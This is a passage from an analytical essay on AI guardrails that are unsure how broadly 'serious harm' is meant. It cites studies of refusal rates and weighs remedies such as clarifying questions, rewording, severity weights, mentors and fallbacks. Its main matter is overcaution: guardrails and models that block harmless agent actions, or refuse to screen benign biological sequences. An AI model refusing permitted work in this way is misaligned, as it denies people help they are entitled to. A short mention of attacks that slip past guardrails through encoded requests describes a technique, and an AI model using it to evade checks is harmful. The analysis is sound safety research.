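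In a separate test, the researchers had the agent choose arms evenly for another 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or early endings, and measured how often the candidate-set estimate exceeded the true risk. In theory, the estimate should be high enough at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. This bound is 90% at α = 0.0001, but for any α above about 0.001 it is negative and guarantees nothing. For larger values of α, the observed frequency was well above the bound.

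But among arms with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Most of its overestimates were for safer arms, so it could be too strict with harmless actions and too lenient with dangerous ones.

The experiment tests uncertainty about rewards rather than meaning, and nearly every reward is evidence about which list is correct. A guardrail uncertain whether "serious harm" includes distress may never receive such evidence, so its over-refusal could last longer. The agent also loses only future rewards when it ends an episode, so refusing is always safe in the simulation. However, the company's guardrail might have only a few candidate readings, which would make a low α less restrictive.

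### Refusal rates of existing guardrails

Current guardrails usually use a language model or a smaller classifier to apply written rules. None of the guardrails below assigns weights to several readings of a rule, but their refusal rates give some idea of how one that did might behave.

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of principles. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran a new version of these classifiers on real traffic without letting it block anything, and compared it with the previous year's system. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested guardrails for AI agents that write and run code. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked general-purpose models to screen biological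 sequences for danger and counted how often they refused the task.

| System | Material | Share flagged, interrupted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | All production traffic | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | All production traffic | 0.05% |
| Jev 1.14 with one-sentence rules | 252 harmless agent actions | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14 with examples added to the rules | The same 252 actions | 4.8% |
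| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 benign sequences | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 benign sequences | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 benign sequences | 0% |

The rates for Anthropic's classifiers are low partly because almost nobody asks about such weapons. The 2026 system flags only 0.05% of traffic, but if 0.1% of conversations were legitimate questions about dangerous microbes and all the flags were on those questions, it would flag half of them. Some of the flagged conversations were presumably harmful, so the classifiers' rates are upper limits on the share of all traffic that was needlessly refused.

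Refusal rates can be high close to a dangerous topic. In the sequence test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the 100 sequences that stood in for toxins, and Opus 4.8 refused 71, so both models could at least partly tell the two groups of sequences apart. Haiku 4.5 refused none from either group. The task was itself a safety check, so each refusal left a sequence unscreened, and abstaining was again not obviously the safe choice.

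Beno's test is the closest to a guardrail with many readings of "harm". Jev 1.14 is a decision model, which answers a list of questions with probabilities instead of text. It assessed each action against 23 rules, such as one about permanently deleting data, and any score of 0.5 or more interrupted the agent. With one-sentence definitions, its false-positive rate was 2.49% per rule. If the false alarms were independent, 23 such rules would interrupt 44% of harmless actions. Jev actually interrupted 30.6%, which suggests that the false alarms often fell on the same actions, though the 2.49% also includes false alarms on actions that broke some other rule.

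Even the improved rate of 4.8% could disrupt an agent that takes many steps. If interruptions were independent, a task with 20 harmless actions would have a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once.

The comparison with readings is limited because all 23 of Beno's rules were in force, so stopping an action that broke any of them was correct. With 23 readings of one rule, at most one is usually intended, and an action can violate the other 22 without doing anything the rule was meant to prevent. A guardrail could therefore refuse too much even if it always judged correctly whether an action violated a reading. Another limit is that language models wrote and labelled the test actions.

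High refusal rates do not necessarily mean strong protection. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models flagged safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. Yet guardrail models in the comparison were still vulnerable to harmful requests that attackers disguised with simple codes.

It can also be unclear which component refused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separated the refusals of a guardrail from those of the model behind it. The guardrail accounted for 28 of 62 refusals in one setting and 98 of 99 in another, where it had different material to read. A developer who counted only the total could credit or blame the guardrail for refusals that the model would have made anyway.

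The most worrying result for a guardrail with explicit readings may come from *LPG* (2026). The paper took cases that broke a written rule, then deleted that rule and kept the others, so that "safe" became the correct verdict. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for applying such rules, did so in only 36%. If the electricity company's guardrail used a model like DynaGuard-8B, it might keep treating distress as harm under reading A, which excludes distress. The harm probability under A would then be too high, and ruling out C would do little to reduce the refusals.

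### When a question is worth the delay

The most direct remedy is to ask the people who wrote the harm description what they meant. If they rule out C, the warning's average harm probability falls from 0.071 to 0.027. With α = 0.04, the candidate-set estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.10, so the guardrail allows the warning. The log-odds rule still blocks it if the baseline is 0.001, because going from 0.001 to 0.027 raises the log-odds by 3.3, above the rule's threshold of 1.

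Whether to ask depends on what the answer could change. Suppose again that serious harm is five times as bad as blocking a letter, and count the cost of blocking as 1. If the company sends the warning without asking, the expected cost is 5 × 0.071, or about 0.35. If it could get a certain answer first, it would block the warning when C was intended, at a cost of 1, and otherwise send it, at an expected cost of 5 × 0.027, or about 0.135. The expected cost with the answer is then

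0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.135 ≈ 0.18

The answer reduces the loss by about 0.175, so asking is worthwhile if the delay is less than 17.5% as bad as blocking the letter. If the answer is right only 95% of the time, this threshold drops to about 12.5%.

The answer helps more with a guardrail that would otherwise block the warning because of C. Even if the answer is only 95% reliable, the guardrail's expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.23.

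An answer about what "harm" means also applies to later letters, while an answer about one customer's savings helps with only one. If the company plans to send 1,000 similar warnings, the 95% reliable answer about meaning is worth as much as avoiding 125 needless refusals, so it could justify a long wait.

Waiting can also do harm. The warning gives the customer ten days to pay, and a week's delay would leave her three. In the case of the oxygen machine there is no time to ask, so the company would have to decide in advance how to handle foreseeable emergencies. And if the guardrail flags hundreds of harmless actions a day for review, staff may start approving them without reading the requests.

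### Clearer wording and degrees of harm

Rewording the description can prevent many of these questions. Beno compared one-sentence rules with versions that added examples and counterexamples, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. With the additions, Jev 1.14 interrupted fewer harmless actions and detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%. On a smaller set of new scenarios, it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. The additions helped Clef Flash detect more violations in the new scenarios, but its interruptions rose from 3 to 7.

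Jev 1.14 and two other strong models did about as well when ordinary paragraphs described the same boundaries without concrete examples. Beno concludes that the extra information about the rules helped these models more than its format did. The language models that wrote the additions had access to the rulebook used to label the test cases, so they could supply boundaries that the short definitions had left out. This is good evidence that a guardrail refuses less when somebody explains the intended reading, but such an explanation cannot help a committee that never agreed on a reading.

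Anthropic's experience also suggests that it helps to write down what is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a list of harmless topics that developers used to generate training examples. Leaving out these examples made the classifiers less robust against attacks. In preliminary tests, the developers reduced false positives by finding topics that the classifiers refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

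However, an explicit exception can become a loophole. If the company writes that "distress at a correct bill" is not serious harm, an agent could send a frightened customer the same correct bill every hour. The new wording may leave almost no probability that this counts as harm, whereas the old wording left some. Rewording therefore works best for exceptions that would still be acceptable if an agent used them as often as it could.

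Weighting harms by severity would also reduce refusals. Suppose the company counts bodily injury as 1, heavy financial loss as 0.5 and distress as 0.1. If it definitely meant C, the warning's expected severity is

0.001 × 1 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1 ≈ 0.13

The three probabilities are for injury, financial loss without injury, and distress alone. Even under C, the result is below 0.2, so the company could accept the warning without ruling out C. The phone call about the oxygen machine is also better than silence, at about 0.1 compared with 0.30.

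Using expected severity instead of the probability of harm need not weaken the guarantee for the candidate-set rule. If the true theory is in the set, the highest expected severity in the set is at least as high as the true expected severity, just as with probabilities. But a company that profits from frightening letters has a reason to give distress a low severity score. The severity scale can also be uncertain, and if the guardrail considers several possible scales and uses the most cautious, much of the over-refusal may return.

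### Learning from a mentor

To address overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea they take from Cohen and Hutter. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

Cohen and Hutter's agent tries to collect reward in an unknown environment. It keeps its most probable theories of the environment, enough to cover a set share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories. To decide whether to ask for help, it also samples one theory of the environment and one of how the mentor behaves. If the mentor's sampled behaviour would earn more than the agent's cautious plan by more than a randomly drawn margin, the mentor takes the next action. The mentor also does so if the cautious plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

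Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls towards zero, so caution does not keep this agent inactive forever. The proof requires the true environment and the mentor's actual policy to be among the theories, and an exact version of the agent is too hard to compute in general. The result also concerns the long run, so the electricity company could not use it to work out how many letters its staff would have to write.

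Demonstrations can also provide evidence about meaning. Suppose staff who meant C would send a warning like this one in 10% of similar cases, and staff who meant A or B would send one in 80%. Each warning then divides the odds of C by eight, so two warnings reduce its probability from 5% to less than 0.1%. But staff may send warnings because they have targets to meet, even though they think the distress is serious harm. The guardrail would then draw the wrong conclusion about what the company means from what its staff usually do.

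Another of Cohen and Hutter's results is that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. This could stop an agent from causing a new kind of disaster without anyone having to interpret "serious harm". It does not help with panic attacks, because earlier letters have probably already caused some.

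A mentor who acts also differs from a supervisor who approves the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if they would never have come up with it themselves. Having staff write the letters avoids this problem, but it takes much more of their time.

### Budgets and fallbacks

The company could set a limit on total risk and let the guardrail use it up gradually, instead of applying the same limit to every letter. Bengio and colleagues mention such a risk budget in their 2026 paper but leave the details to future work, including whether the budget should reset after each episode.

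A budget based on the average would hide how much the expected harm depends on the intended reading. If the company sends 100 warnings, the expected number of customers seriously harmed is about 7, but 90 if the company meant C.

The company could instead keep a separate running total of expected harms for each reading. If each total were limited to 10, it could send 11 warnings before the limit for C stopped it. This is less restrictive than blocking all 100 and limits the damage if C was intended. However, the agent might use up the limit on unimportant letters early in the month, and resetting the totals often would let the overall expected harm grow without limit.

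When the guardrail blocks something, the fallback determines how much is lost. With Anthropic's newer classifiers, little is lost, because a suspicious conversation goes to a more accurate classifier before the system refuses anything. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier. This works when the problem is the first classifier's lower accuracy, but a second classifier given the same words may leave just as much uncertainty about whether "serious harm" includes distress.

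For the disconnection warning, a better fallback would be to send a plain notice that staff have already approved and postpone the disconnection until a person has reviewed the case. The postponement matters most, since without it a guardrail meant to spare the customer a panic attack could lead to her losing her electricity. The delay costs the company some unpaid electricity, and staff have to prepare a fallback for each kind of action in advance.

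A fallback also has to be acceptable under the readings of "harm" that led to the refusal, or the guardrail would have to block it too. Sometimes no option is acceptable. For the resident with the oxygen machine, for example, both the phone call and silence are dangerous. The guardrail then has to choose the less harmful option, and a rule that only compares each action with a threshold cannot do that.
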